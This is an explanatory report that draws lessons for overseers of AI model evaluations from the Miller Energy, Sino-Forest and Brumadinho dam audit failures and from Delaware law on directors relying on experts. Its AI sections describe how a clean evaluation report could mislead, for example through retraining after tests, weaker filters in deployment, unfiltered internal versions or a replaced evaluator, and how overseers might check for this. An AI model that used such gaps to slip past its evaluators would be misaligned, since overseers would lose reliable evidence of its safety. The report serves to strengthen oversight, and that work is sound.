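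### Signs that the value was too high

An auditor could have doubted the $480 million figure without understanding petroleum engineering. The previous owner had marketed the same properties to 40 potential buyers from December 2008, with help from a leading financial advisory firm, and received no bids. At a bankruptcy auction in July 2009, the two highest bidders offered about $8 million and $7 million, but neither completed the purchase. In September the court allowed the owner to abandon the properties. Miller Energy then expressed interest and won a new auction.

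The losing bidders in that auction included Nabors Industries, a drilling company with $21 billion in assets, according to the SEC staff. Such a company is unlikely to have let properties worth $480 million go for less than $5 million. Hall testified that the market was "very depressed" at the time, but a depressed market was a reason to record a lower value, since fair value depends on market conditions on the purchase date.

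### The first auditor

Carlton Vogt, a partner at the accounting firm Sherb & Co., led the first audit of these figures. The SEC's staff alleged that Vogt planned to check the reserve report largely by verifying the engineers' credentials. The engineers were qualified in petroleum engineering, but their firm had no experience estimating fair value. Vogt's file contained only one page of the report, which included the engineers' disclaimer.

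In December 2009 Vogt warned Miller Energy's management that the lack of control over Hall's cost estimates was a "concerning void". But SEC staff alleged that Vogt then did little to test the estimates beyond asking about them, and left the testing of the oil and gas valuation to a junior employee who was not a certified public accountant. Vogt settled in June 2016. The SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions* (2016) turned these allegations into formal findings, which Vogt neither admitted nor denied.

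Before settling, Vogt argued in *Answer of Carlton W. Vogt, III to Order Instituting Proceedings* that the seller had bought substantially the same assets only two years earlier at a comparable price. The SEC staff replied that the earlier purchase had included other properties that accounted for most of the price. In its own accounts, the seller valued the part that Miller Energy bought at about $114 million, and the staff said that Vogt had received a spreadsheet showing this. Vogt had also travelled to Alaska to see the assets, but nobody disputed that they existed.

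Vogt also argued that other overseers had accepted the work. The PCAOB had reviewed the audit papers without raising any issues, KPMG had approved the same valuation a year later, and the SEC's own disclosure reviewers had sent six comment letters without calling the reserve report deficient. But the SEC staff alleged that Miller Energy had never given the disclosure reviewers the documents behind its valuation. They alleged that the company had instead sent a later reserve report, which used higher oil prices and gave a value of $543 million, and had falsely suggested that it had adjusted this figure down to $368 million. If so, the reviewers' failure to object was hardly evidence about the original report.

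### KPMG's audit

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, took over the audit in 2011 and also gave Miller Energy a clean opinion. Unlike Vogt's small team, KPMG had its own valuation specialists. But the lead partner, John Riordan, set the scope of their work despite having no experience in oil and gas. The SEC held that the specialists' expertise did not make up for his inexperience.

KPMG tested parts of the valuation. It considered different assumptions about oil prices and the discount rate, and based its discount rate on a group of comparable companies. The SEC staff objected that most of these companies were tiny and unprofitable, and nearly all had an effective tax rate of zero. But the reserve report forecast total pre-tax profits of $630 million, so a buyer would have expected to pay tax.

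The SEC (2017) found that KPMG and Riordan had not properly assessed the risks of taking on Miller Energy as a client or staffed the audit. It also found that they had not adequately addressed known facts that should have raised serious doubts about the valuation, and that they had missed the double counting.

A specialist can competently check a discount rate without finding out that the company supplied the drilling costs, or that the pipelines are counted again in a separate document. Whoever sets the scope of the specialist's work needs the understanding of the field that the audit rules require. Without it, they may not realise that the value also depends on those costs and on whether the pipelines are counted twice.

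The SEC staff also alleged that KPMG had apparently changed the wording of a letter from Miller Energy to the SEC's disclosure reviewers. Boyd's June 2011 draft described the broker's report as an estimate of replacement cost, "not fair market value". In the final letter, Miller Energy wrote instead that the broker had used "the cost approach", a recognised way of estimating fair value. A few days before the letter went out, the broker had told Boyd that the study was not meant to serve as an independent appraisal. The SEC's announcement of its settlement with KPMG does not include the allegation about the wording among the findings.

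KPMG accepted a censure, gave up $4.7 million in audit fees, and paid about $560,000 in interest and a $1 million penalty. Riordan paid $25,000 and accepted a suspension from practice before the SEC, but could apply for reinstatement after two years. Neither KPMG nor Riordan admitted or denied the findings. Vogt also lost the right to practise before the SEC and could apply for reinstatement after three years.

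The SEC ordered Boyd and Hall to pay $125,000 each and Miller Energy, by then bankrupt, to pay $5 million. Miller Energy neither admitted nor denied the findings. By September 2022 the SEC had collected less than $1 million under its orders against the company, Boyd, Hall and Vogt, according to its *In the Matter of Miller Energy Resources, Inc., et al*. KPMG separately agreed to pay $35 million to settle an investor lawsuit, as Bloomberg Law's *KPMG’s $35 Million Deal to End Miller Energy Suit Gets Final Nod* (2022) reported.

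### Questions to ask about an AI evaluation

The failures at Miller Energy suggest five questions for an overseer who receives a report on an AI model. One is what the developer asked the evaluator to find out. Suppose an evaluator tests a model to help a developer decide whether its own staff can use it, and the developer later cites the report to support a public release. The tests may have suited the original decision but left out misuse by strangers. The overseer should read the developer's agreement with the evaluator and ask the evaluator whether its findings support the new decision. Miller Energy's engineers could have answered the equivalent question in one phone call. If the evaluator says no, the report may still be a useful starting point, provided someone works out what to add.

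For the source data, the overseer should instead ask which facts came from the developer and whether the developer uses the same ones internally. An evaluator might conclude that serious misuse is unlikely because the developer's monitoring catches 95% of attempts. The overseer should find out who measured the 95% and compare it with the developer's incident records. An auditor who had asked for Miller Energy's internal drilling estimates could have discovered the $13 million wells. Vogt's email shows that it isn't enough to notice that nobody has checked the data.

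Overseers should also ask whether the evaluator wrote this version of the report and which of the results are its own. A developer could summarise an outside evaluation and leave out the limitations, or attribute to the evaluator figures that it only repeated. The safest course is to get the full report directly from the evaluator. Miller Energy's auditors received the broker's study from the company, but the broker could have told them that it had not estimated any replacement costs.

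An evaluator's finding should fit what else is known about the model. For example, a report that a model is poor at cyberattacks should be consistent with tests of similar models and with the model's behaviour in ordinary use. A conflict doesn't prove that the report is wrong, just as the low price Miller Energy paid didn't prove that its valuation was wrong, but somebody should be able to explain it. The comparison also has to be fair. Vogt compared Miller Energy's properties with a larger group, and an overseer could make a similar mistake by comparing a model that has internet access with one that doesn't. It is also worth asking the developer for a list of every evaluator it approached, including any that declined the work or whose findings it did not use, because an overseer would otherwise be unlikely to learn of a refusal like that of the first engineering firm.

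The overseer also needs someone on its own side who knows enough to decide what the evaluator should examine. A regulator could hire excellent security testers but give them a version of a model without the tools that customers will have. The testers might do everything the regulator asked and still miss the main danger. Before relying on the result, the official responsible should be able to explain why it supports the decision, and should ask the testers what else they would have examined if they had set the scope. An overseer that needs a technical adviser should hire one before agreeing on the scope, because it may be too late to run the missing tests once the report arrives.

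## Sino-Forest: a timber valuation that did not establish ownership

The auditors of Sino-Forest, a Toronto-listed company that traded in Chinese timber, watched a forestry consultant measure trees but had no independent evidence that the company owned them.

### The business and its collapse

Sino-Forest mostly bought standing timber (trees still in the ground), held it for a few years and sold it uncut. According to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Reasons and Decision* (2017), it ran most of this trade through subsidiaries in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), which could not hold bank accounts in mainland China. Sino-Forest therefore told its customers to pay its suppliers directly, and recorded each payment both as income from a sale and as the price of new timber. No cash passed through its own accounts, so the auditors had none to trace. At the end of 2010 the BVI subsidiaries'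 timber made up about US$2.5 billion of the US$3.1 billion of timber on the balance sheet, and their sales had produced 70% of Sino-Forest's revenue since 2007.

The usual proof of owning trees in China is a certificate from the local forestry bureau that gives each plot's boundaries and official register number. Sino-Forest's mainland subsidiaries had such certificates for some of their timber, but the BVI subsidiaries had none. For the BVI subsidiaries' timber, Sino-Forest relied on letters of confirmation that it drafted itself and asked the bureaus to stamp. The letters gave no precise locations. Bureau officials later said they did not track sales of timber without land, so it is unclear how they could have confirmed any.

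Investors put about US$3 billion into Sino-Forest between 2003 and 2010. On 2 June 2011 Muddy Waters, which had bet that the share price would fall, published a report calling the company a "near total fraud". The shares fell from CA$18.21 to CA$1.99 within three weeks. A committee of independent directors could verify registered title to only about 18% of the timber. Sino-Forest sought protection from its creditors in March 2012. The company that took over its remaining assets valued the BVI timber at nothing, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Reasons and Decision* (2018) on penalties for the executives.

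### What Pöyry examined

Sino-Forest hired Pöyry, a forestry consultancy, to value its timber every year. As the Ontario Securities Commission described the process, Sino-Forest sent Pöyry a spreadsheet that listed its plantations by county, species and year of planting. Pöyry visited a sample and estimated the present value of the income from harvesting all the trees on the list. It assumed that Sino-Forest owned them, and did not review the purchase contracts, the certificates or the bureaus' letters.

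Pöyry chose which county or city to visit, and Sino-Forest supplied the maps when the consultants arrived. Alfred Hung, the executive who dealt with Pöyry, testified that the consultants then picked plantations at random and had satisfied themselves that the maps were accurate. But picking plantations at random from a company's maps cannot show that the company owns the land.

The sample was also small. Pöyry visited no more than 0.5% of the timber holdings in each year from 2007 to 2009, whereas a manager on the audit team guessed 1% or 2%. Pöyry disclosed in its 2009 report that the estate was "significantly under-sampled" for estimating growth and yield. On the day of the Muddy Waters report, it told analysts that it had largely relied on its client's figures for area.

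The valuation did not match Sino-Forest's business either. The same audit manager testified that Pöyry assumed the trees would be sold over about ten years, as an ordinary forestry company would sell them, while Sino-Forest's business model was to sell them within three to five. Pöyry told the auditors that it could not adapt its model. The chair of Sino-Forest's audit committee later described the valuations as "what if" calculations.

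### What the auditors asked, and what they paid

Ernst & Young audited Sino-Forest's accounts for 2007 to 2010. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Statement of Allegations* (2012) quotes an email exchange between members of the audit team. One auditor asked how they knew that the trees Pöyry was inspecting belonged to Sino-Forest. A colleague believed that the company "could show us trees anywhere and we would not know the difference". The commission's staff did not name the auditors or date the emails, and their quotation of the reply ends in an ellipsis, so the colleague may have gone on to qualify it. Staff alleged that the team never adequately dealt with the problem.

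Staff alleged that Ernst & Young had too little evidence that the BVI timber existed and that Sino-Forest owned it. The auditors had joined a few of Pöyry's visits and watched the consultants work, but they had no part in choosing or locating the plantations and did nothing of their own to confirm that Sino-Forest owned them. They reviewed every purchase contract without asking why the ownership certificate and the villagers' authorisation of the sale, both listed as attachments, were always missing. Several senior partners could not read the contracts, which were in Chinese, and relied on informal translations by colleagues.

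Ernst & Young settled in September 2014 without admitting or denying the facts. In the Ontario Securities Commission's *Settlement Agreement* (2014), staff kept their main allegations about the audits but left out the emails, the language problem and the charge that Ernst & Young had itself made misleading statements. Staff added that the auditors had not explicitly told Pöyry they would rely on its valuation as evidence that the timber existed. They said they had found no evidence of dishonesty by Ernst & Young.

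The firm paid the commission CA$8 million, CA$6.5 million of it for Sino-Forest and the rest for its audits of a Chinese shoe manufacturer. It also paid CA$117 million to settle investors' lawsuits over Sino-Forest. The law firms involved called this the largest such settlement by an auditor in Canadian history, according to The Canadian Press' *OSC files allegations in Sino-Forest case* (2012).

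The commissioner who approved the 2014 settlement thought its CA$8 million probably exceeded any penalty the commission could have imposed. In the Ontario Securities Commission's *Oral Ruling and Reasons* (2014), he noted that contested hearings would have taken at least 100 days and that both sides risked losing. Because the case settled, the commission never ruled on whether Ernst & Young had broken auditing standards, and the firm never had to defend the emails at a hearing of its own.

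The case against the executives went to a full hearing that lasted 188 days. In 2017 the Ontario Securities Commission found that the chief executive, Allen Chan, and three colleagues had committed fraud by secretly controlling supposedly independent suppliers, backdating contracts and deceiving the auditors. The panel found no evidence that anyone had transferred ownership of the BVI timber to Sino-Forest. It fined Chan CA$5 million in 2018, and a court upheld the findings and penalties the next year, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Court dismisses appeal by former Sino-Forest executives* (2019). In a separate civil case, an Ontario court ordered Chan to pay US$2.6 billion, according to Lexpert's *SFC Litigation Trust (Trustee of) v. Chan*.

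Even a careful auditor can miss an organised deception, so the fraud findings do not prove that the audits were negligent. Sino-Forest's executives arranged the supposedly independent letters in which customers and suppliers confirmed their dealings to the auditors. Two major Chinese law firms also wrongly believed that the BVI subsidiaries could obtain ownership certificates. But the auditors could have noticed the missing attachments and vague locations just by reading the contracts, and the emails suggest that at least two of them understood what the site visits could not prove.

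### Connecting the trees to the accounts

One of the frauds involved a plantation in Gengma County that Sino-Forest had actually bought, and a mainland subsidiary held the official certificate for it. Sino-Forest then created fictitious contracts in which a BVI subsidiary bought the same plantation, and in 2010 it recorded US$231 million of revenue from tree sales that never happened. A consultant who visited Gengma could have measured every tree correctly and confirmed that the group owned them without discovering that the accounts included them twice.

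Even if all of Pöyry's measurements were right, they could not show the auditors who owned the trees or which entry in the accounts the measurements supported, so hiring a better forester would not have helped. In their case against Ernst & Young, staff did not accuse Pöyry of measuring trees badly or of favouring its client.

The auditors could have started from the accounts instead of the trees, by picking a BVI purchase contract themselves, working out from it exactly where the timber should be, and asking Pöyry to go there. This check would have failed at the first contract, because neither the BVI contracts nor their attachments contained enough information to find the trees. Pöyry could have visited ten times as many sites using Sino-Forest's maps without exposing this problem.

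The auditors also needed proof of title from someone other than Sino-Forest. With a plot number, they could have asked the forestry bureau who owned the plot and checked that no other subsidiary had already claimed it. The plot numbers in the BVI survey reports did not match any official register. The surveying firm was not independent either. Company filings listed the head of Sino-Forest's timber-buying department as a 10% shareholder, and a former director of two Sino-Forest subsidiaries held 80%.

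Ernst & Young considered visiting the forestry bureaus during its 2010 audit, after a business contact of a retired partner passed on a rumour that some of Sino-Forest's transactions were not genuine. The chief financial officer replied that management, and Chan in particular, did not support the idea. The auditors decided the visits were unnecessary.

The visits might not have established ownership. When the independent directors' advisers went to nine bureaus in 2011, Sino-Forest's managers arranged and attended the meetings. At one meeting, the person they introduced as a senior official had left that post and was working for Sino-Forest as a paid consultant. The advisers also tried to locate plantations, but the two plots they found with the help of company maps covered only 147 of about 467,000 hectares. In a larger test, Sino-Forest produced maps for only about 1% of the BVI land.

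But if the auditors still had too little evidence of ownership, they could have declined to give a clean opinion without proving that the trees belonged to somebody else.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

An AI evaluator can also accurately test something other than what the overseer is deciding about. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March, and the developer trains it further in April and releases it in May under the same name. Even if the developer did not intend to deceive anyone, the report describes a model that customers never use.

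The weights can also stay the same while the system around them changes. A model's behaviour depends on the developer's standing instructions, the filters that block dangerous requests, the tools it can use and settings such as how long it may reason before answering.

| What may differ | How a clean report could mislead | What the overseer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training after the tests gave the model a dangerous ability | A digital fingerprint of the weights at testing and at release |
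| Safeguards | The filters blocked more during the tests than they do for customers | The same harmful requests, sent through a customer account |
| Tools and settings | The tested version had no internet access or less time to reason | Configuration records for both versions |
| Internal versions | Staff use a version without the filters | A full list of versions in use and who has access to them |

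Some differences are deliberate and useful. An evaluator may test a model without its filters to find out what it could do for someone who got past them. If the model cannot help with a serious cyberattack without filters, adding them will not make it more dangerous. But this test cannot show whether the filters work, so an overseer who relies on them needs a separate test of the model with its filters on.

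The fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights will almost certainly change the hash. An evaluator could record the hash with its results, and the overseer could compare it with the hash of the released model. But if the developer calculates both, the overseer is much like an auditor using Sino-Forest's maps. Someone independent should calculate the hash on the servers used for the test, and later on a sample of the servers that handle customer requests. A mismatch may only mean that the developer compressed the model to make it cheaper to run, so it would not prove that the model is dangerous. The developer should then explain the change, and the evaluator should repeat the tests that it could affect.

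An evaluator without access to the weights cannot calculate a hash, but it can compare behaviour. Suppose the tested version refused 380 of an evaluator's 400 private harmful requests (95%). After release, the evaluator sends the same requests from accounts that the developer does not recognise, and the model refuses only 352 (88%). If nothing had changed, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons, so the overseer would have good reason to ask the developer what it had altered. Similar refusal rates would be weaker evidence that the model was unchanged, because the two versions could still behave differently on other requests. The developer might also suspend accounts that send so many harmful requests, so the overseer may need to agree on the method with the developer in advance, without revealing the accounts or the timing.

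An overseer cannot use a customer account to check a model that only the developer's staff can reach. Staff may use such a model before release, with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems. The overseer should get a list of every version in internal use, choose some, and ask for the test results for each. It should also compare the list with records of what is running on the developer's servers, because it cannot select a version the developer left off the list.

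A confirmed match between the tested model and the one in use lasts only until the next update. The overseer and developer should agree beforehand which changes the developer must report and which require new tests. If the developer allows no independent check, the overseer can still treat the report as evidence about the model the evaluator tested, but has only the developer's word that this is the model in use.

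## Brumadinho: a dam certified as stable before it collapsed

Unlike Sino-Forest's forestry consultant, who never examined who owned the trees, the engineers who certified a Brazilian mining dam in 2018 examined the right question, whether the dam was stable. They calculated a safety margin well below the level experts had recommended, but declared the dam stable anyway. It collapsed four months after their second declaration.

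Dam I held tailings, the wet waste left from processing iron ore, at the Córrego do Feijão mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. The engineers who certified the dam as stable worked for a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. The dam collapsed at about 12:28 p.m. on 25 January 2019, and the mud crushed a canteen that Vale had built below the dam. The collapse killed 270 people and two unborn babies, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement by the claimants' law firm. Some counts include the unborn babies and give the death toll as 272.

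### A regulator that relied on signatures

Brazil's mining regulator, now called the National Mining Agency (ANM), had a few dozen inspectors for several hundred mining dams and did not assess each dam's stability itself. Instead, the owner of a dam like Dam I had to file a declaration of stability, signed by an engineer, twice a year. If the owner could not produce one, the regulator could shut the dam down.

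The owner chose the engineers, paid them and gave them most of their data. The audit rules would class them as company specialists, so the regulator had reason to test the data and evaluate the methods. But a stability declaration contained only a conclusion, and the calculations were in a separate technical report. A regulator that read only the declaration could not tell a dam with a wide safety margin from one that had barely passed.

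### The factor of safety

Engineers measure the stability of a slope by its factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength that resists sliding ÷ load that drives it

At a safety factor of 1, the slope is about to fail. At 1.3, it could lose 23% of its strength before reaching that point, and at 1.09 it could lose only 8%.

The margin also has to cover mistakes in the estimate, since nobody knows the strength of a large mass of tailings exactly. Suppose errors in the calculated factor follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that the true factor is below 1 is then about one in 740 if the engineers calculate 1.3, but nearly one in five if they calculate 1.09.

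The strength of wet tailings also depends on how fast conditions change. When a load increases slowly, water drains out of the gaps between the grains, and the grains keep pressing on one another. When it increases quickly, the water has no time to escape, and in loose tailings its pressure rises and pushes the grains apart. The material can then suddenly flow like a liquid, which engineers call flow liquefaction. Engineers therefore calculate one factor of safety for "drained" conditions and another for "undrained" ones, and a dam can do well on the first and badly on the second.

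Liquefaction was a particular danger at Dam I because its builders had used the upstream method, in which each new section of the wall rests partly on tailings already in the dam. If those tailings liquefy, the wall loses its foundation.

### How 1.09 became a pass

In late 2017 the consultancy Potamos, which was studying the risks at Dam I alongside TÜV SÜD, calculated an undrained safety factor of 1.06. At about the same time, an international panel of experts convened by Vale recommended a minimum of 1.3 for this kind of analysis. TÜV SÜD then carried out the dam's periodic safety review without Potamos. It calculated a factor of 1.09, adopted a minimum of 1.05, and declared the dam stable in June 2018 and again in September.

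| Undrained factor of safety | Value | Loss of strength that would bring the dam to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated by Potamos | 1.06 | 6% |
| Calculated by TÜV SÜD | 1.09 | 8% |
| Minimum adopted by TÜV SÜD | 1.05 | 5% |
| Minimum recommended by Vale's expert panel | 1.3 | 23% |

Potamos's 1.06 and TÜV SÜD's 1.09 hardly differ. Both meet TÜV SÜD's minimum and fall short of the panel's. The declaration therefore depended on the choice of minimum, not on any new evidence that the dam was stronger.

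TÜV SÜD could make that choice because the Brazilian technical standard at the time set no minimum for undrained conditions and left it to the engineer's judgement. A thin margin can be justified only if the owner can control everything that might trigger liquefaction. TÜV SÜD recommended that Vale avoid likely triggers, such as blasting nearby or driving heavy machinery on the dam, but Vale could not control rain, which can also be a trigger.

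### Evidence of pressure

In May 2018, about a month before the first declaration, a TÜV SÜD engineer emailed colleagues that Dam I would probably fall short of 1.3. The engineer wrote that, strictly speaking, in that case they could not sign the declaration, and the mine would have to stop work immediately. The engineer also predicted that Vale would throw them "against the wall", as always, and ask whether they would sign if the dam did not pass.

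After the collapse, the same engineer told police that a Vale manager had asked whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign. The engineer had understood this as pressure to sign or risk losing the contract. The manager denied applying any pressure.

The email is better evidence than the testimony, because an engineer under suspicion has a motive to blame the client. *Feijão Dam B-1 (Brazil, 2019)*, a case study of the collapse, reports that police arrested two engineers who had inspected the dam, along with three Vale employees. The email dates from May 2018, before the collapse, when nobody had that motive. It shows that at least one engineer regarded 1.3 as the proper minimum and expected the client to object to a refusal. It does not prove that this expectation caused the change to 1.05, since the engineers could have found the lower figure convincing when they finished the analysis.

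TÜV SÜD also had other consulting contracts with Vale, so it could have lost more than one fee by refusing to certify the dam. It had already worked on the dam's risk study, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Self-interest, self-review and intimidation, three of the five threats to objectivity in the audit rules, were therefore present.

According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale first gave the September declaration to another engineering firm, Tractebel, and moved the work to TÜV SÜD after Tractebel would not certify Dam I on the basis of TÜV SÜD's analysis. When the SEC (2022) sued Vale for misleading investors, it similarly alleged that Vale had removed auditors and firms that threatened its ability to obtain declarations of stability, and had concealed information from those that remained.

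Vale denied the SEC's allegations and promised to defend itself vigorously, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). It resolved the case for $55.9 million in March 2023, according to NYU Law's database of SEC cases, so no trial tested the evidence. TÜV SÜD argues that its declarations complied with the Brazilian law of the time, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter* (December 2026). This may be true, since the rules set no minimum for undrained conditions, but an overseer would still want to know why the engineers departed from the figure they first applied.

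### The court cases

By December 2026 no court had convicted anyone over the deaths. Brazilian prosecutors have charged 11 former Vale directors, managers and engineers and four TÜV SÜD employees, according to Agência Brasil (2026). Preliminary hearings were due to run from February 2026 to May 2027, and the judge may then send the case to a jury.

Fabio Schvartsman, a former Vale chief executive, became the sixteenth defendant in April. An appeal court had dismissed the case against him in 2024 for lack of evidence of involvement, but the Superior Court of Justice overturned the dismissal, Agência Brasil (2026) reported. Prosecutors argue that Schvartsman knew of the risks and failed to act, according to *Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO*. In June the Superior Court of Justice was considering requests that could invalidate the criminal case, according to Costa (2026)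 in *Brumadinho*. The case was still open in early December, when one of the accused engineers mentioned it while testifying in Germany.

That testimony was part of a civil case in Munich, where about 1,500 claimants are seeking more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD. The court must decide whether the German parent company shares responsibility for its Brazilian subsidiary's work. *Unfall* (Knauth, 2026) covers the first day of the December hearings, when the Brazilian engineer testified that a German colleague was seen as a kind of superior. The claimants' lawyer said that Brazilian staff had shown this colleague a presentation about their doubts, and that the decision to certify the dam had followed immediately. In late November, the court was still waiting for technical reports it had commissioned, according to the Catholic news agency KNA (2026), in *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen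 Staudammbruch geht weiter*.

Munich prosecutors have also been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019, but have not decided whether to bring charges. The time limit expires in January 2029, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the complaint.

### What caused the collapse

NS Energy (2019) reported that Vale's legal advisers appointed four outside experts to find the technical cause of the collapse. Their *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the tailings had liquefied. The dam was steep, and poor drainage kept its water level high. Water had at times collected near the crest and left weak tailings there, and part of the upper slope rested on weak material. The high iron content made the tailings heavy, and bonds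 between the grains made them stiff but brittle.

The panel described the dam as marginally stable and attributed the collapse to two combined effects. The tailings had been deforming very slowly under their own weight, and heavy rain in late 2018 then weakened the material above the water level. A later modelling study at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia also found that the dam had liquefied, but identified the drilling of a borehole as the likely trigger. Under either explanation, the dam was weak enough for a small disturbance to destroy it.

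The panel also found "no apparent signs of distress prior to failure". Vale monitored the dam with radar, survey equipment and instruments that measured water pressure and movement inside it. None of these had detected a significant change, according to *Brumadinho* (2020), a summary of the panel's work. This finding is convenient for Vale, whose advisers chose the panel. Critics had pointed to ample warning signs, according to Claims Journal's *Vale Report Blames Water Level for Brazil Mining Waste Dam Disaster* (2019). The disagreement is partly about whether a warning has to come from the monitoring instruments, since two sets of engineers had already calculated that the dam's safety margin was thin.

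The limits of the method and the failure of objectivity are therefore separate problems. Even an entirely independent firm could not have used a factor of safety to predict that the dam would collapse in January 2019. The calculation could show only that the dam might not survive a disturbance, and it did show that. A better model of liquefaction would have helped little if Vale could replace any firm whose answer it disliked.

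Refusing to certify the dam as stable might have saved lives, even though making it safe would have taken years. The Munich claimants argue that the authorities would have evacuated nearby communities and that workers would have stayed out of the mine. Nobody can be certain of this, but the canteen could have been moved in far less time than it would have taken to drain the dam.

### What the regulator could have seen

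The regulator could have discovered the main weakness by asking TÜV SÜD for the safety factor it had calculated, 1.09, and the minimum it had applied, 1.05. Without repeating the analysis, an official could then have asked where the 1.05 came from and whether other engineers used it. The audit rules call for such questions when an unusual assumption decides the result.

The regulator could also have asked which firms had worked on the dam in the previous year and why they had stopped. A company may change consultants for ordinary reasons such as price, so a change alone proves little. But the regulator would probably have learned of the disagreement by calling Potamos or Tractebel. Finally, it could have asked TÜV SÜD to list its other contracts with Vale.

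Other facts would have been harder to find. The ANM concluded that Vale had withheld information that could have prevented the disaster, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* (2020). In June 2018, for instance, workers found sediment in water from newly installed drains, which the agency said Vale should have reported at once. Questioning the engineers might not have uncovered this, because they may not have known about it.

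In February 2019, weeks after the collapse, Brazil's mining agency, the ANM, banned upstream dams and ordered owners to phase out the existing ones. A federal law confirmed the ban in 2020 and raised the maximum fine to 1 billion reais. The ANM also prohibited mining companies from keeping canteens and offices directly below dams. It set a minimum factor of safety of 1.3 for undrained conditions, which an engineer who calculates 1.09 can now cite when the client asks for a signature.

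When the next declarations fell due at the end of March 2019, more than 50 dams lacked a valid one, and the ANM shut them down. Some of these dams may have been unsafe for years, while others may have been sound but had engineers who preferred not to sign because they had just seen colleagues arrested. In either case, the engineers' willingness to certify had changed much faster than the condition of the dams. However, the owner still hires and pays the engineers, so the reforms left the main conflict of interest in place.

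### Refusing a clean report

An AI developer that can replace its evaluator could obtain a clean report in the same way, and the report would not mention the evaluator that refused. The omission matters because a single clean report can sharply lower the estimated chance of danger, from 20% to 2.6% in the first invented case used earlier.

Suppose instead that one evaluator refuses to issue a clean report and a second, equally good and fully independent, issues one. The chance of danger is then about 32%. If two evaluators refuse before a third agrees, the chance is about 90%. An overseer who sees only the last report would still put it at 2.6%. These figures assume that the last evaluator was honest, so a report issued under pressure would be even weaker evidence of safety.

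A developer that pays an evaluator the same fee whatever it finds can still punish an unfavourable report by hiring someone else next time. TÜV SÜD's engineers were worried about losing a contract. An appointment for several years would protect an evaluator better, provided the developer could not end it early without the overseer's consent. The overseer could consent if the evaluator was slow or incompetent, but should hear the evaluator's side first. American listed companies already have to announce a change of auditor and publish a letter in which the departing auditor agrees or disagrees with the company's account.

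The evaluator and the overseer should also agree on the pass threshold before anyone sees the results. AI evaluation has few accepted thresholds, so an evaluator under pressure could change one as easily as TÜV SÜD did and give a technical reason for it. If the evaluator later has good grounds to change the threshold, it can report the result under both the old and the new one.

An overseer can test these protections by asking the evaluator whether it has ever refused to give a clean report, to whom, and whether that developer hired it again. An evaluator may never have refused because it is new or has only seen safe models. But if it would probably lose work by refusing, the overseer should examine the reasoning behind a clean report before accepting it.

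## Delaware law on directors who rely on experts

A director of a Delaware company who relies on an expert can escape liability even if the expert is wrong, whereas an auditor who relies on one stays responsible for the audit opinion. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the rule for directors matters to any of their directors who approve a model's release based on an outside evaluation.

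Under section 141(e) of the *Delaware General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith upon" the company's records and upon "information, opinions, reports or statements" from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers advice from anyone else the company chose with "reasonable care", on matters that the director reasonably believes are "within such other person's professional or expert competence".

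The protection was more than six decades old when Uebler (2010) wrote about it. Uebler considered it particularly relevant to valuing companies, which is subjective. Good faith is the most important and the trickiest of the three conditions for relying on outside experts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018).

The section does not mention objectivity, so an evaluator's conflict of interest would matter only if it cast doubt on the directors' good faith or on the care taken in choosing the evaluator. The conditions on competence and selection apply only to outsiders. If a safety manager summarises an evaluation for the board, the directors can rely on the summary as an employee's report, for which the section requires only good faith. They may have to rely on such a summary when a government institute tests a model on its own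 initiative, since the company did not select the institute.

### What counts as a report

In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar leasing company Trans Union, was approaching retirement and decided to look for a buyer for the company. The finance department had roughly calculated that a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows much of the price and repays it from the company's own cash, would be easy to finance at $50 a share and very difficult at $60. Van Gorkom chose $55 and took the proposal to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist, without consulting the board. Pritzker agreed to the price, which was well above the market price of $38, and demanded a decision within three days.

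The directors met for about two hours. Van Gorkom, who had not read the merger agreement, spoke for 20 minutes, and copies of it arrived too late for the directors to study. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, told them he considered $55 to be at the low end of fair. They approved the sale, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a social event for the opening of the Chicago opera season, still without reading it.

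In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a trial judge's ruling for the directors and found them grossly negligent. It held that they had received no "report" of the kind section 141(e) covers. Van Gorkom did not know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing. Romans had studied whether a buyer could finance the purchase but had never tried to value the company, so his figures, like Miller Energy's reserve report, did not address the question that mattered. The court held that a report must at least be relevant to the board's decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance".

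The directors could have discovered all this by asking. An hour before the board met, almost every senior manager had opposed the deal, and Romans had objected that the price was too low. No director asked Romans why he put $55 near the bottom of the range of fair prices, or asked to see the study. The outside directors included four chief executives and a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school, so they had enough experience to ask. The court did not require them to hire an outside valuer, and noted that a company's own staff are often better placed to gather the relevant information.

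*Smith v. Van Gorkom* is the only case in which Delaware courts have made disinterested directors pay damages for carelessness, according to Open Casebook. After the ruling, directors' insurance premiums soared, and the state legislature let companies adopt charter clauses that remove directors' liability for damages for breaching the duty of care. These clauses are now standard, though they cannot excuse disloyalty. A court today would probably not hold directors liable on the same facts, according to Open Casebook.

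### How shareholders can defeat the defence

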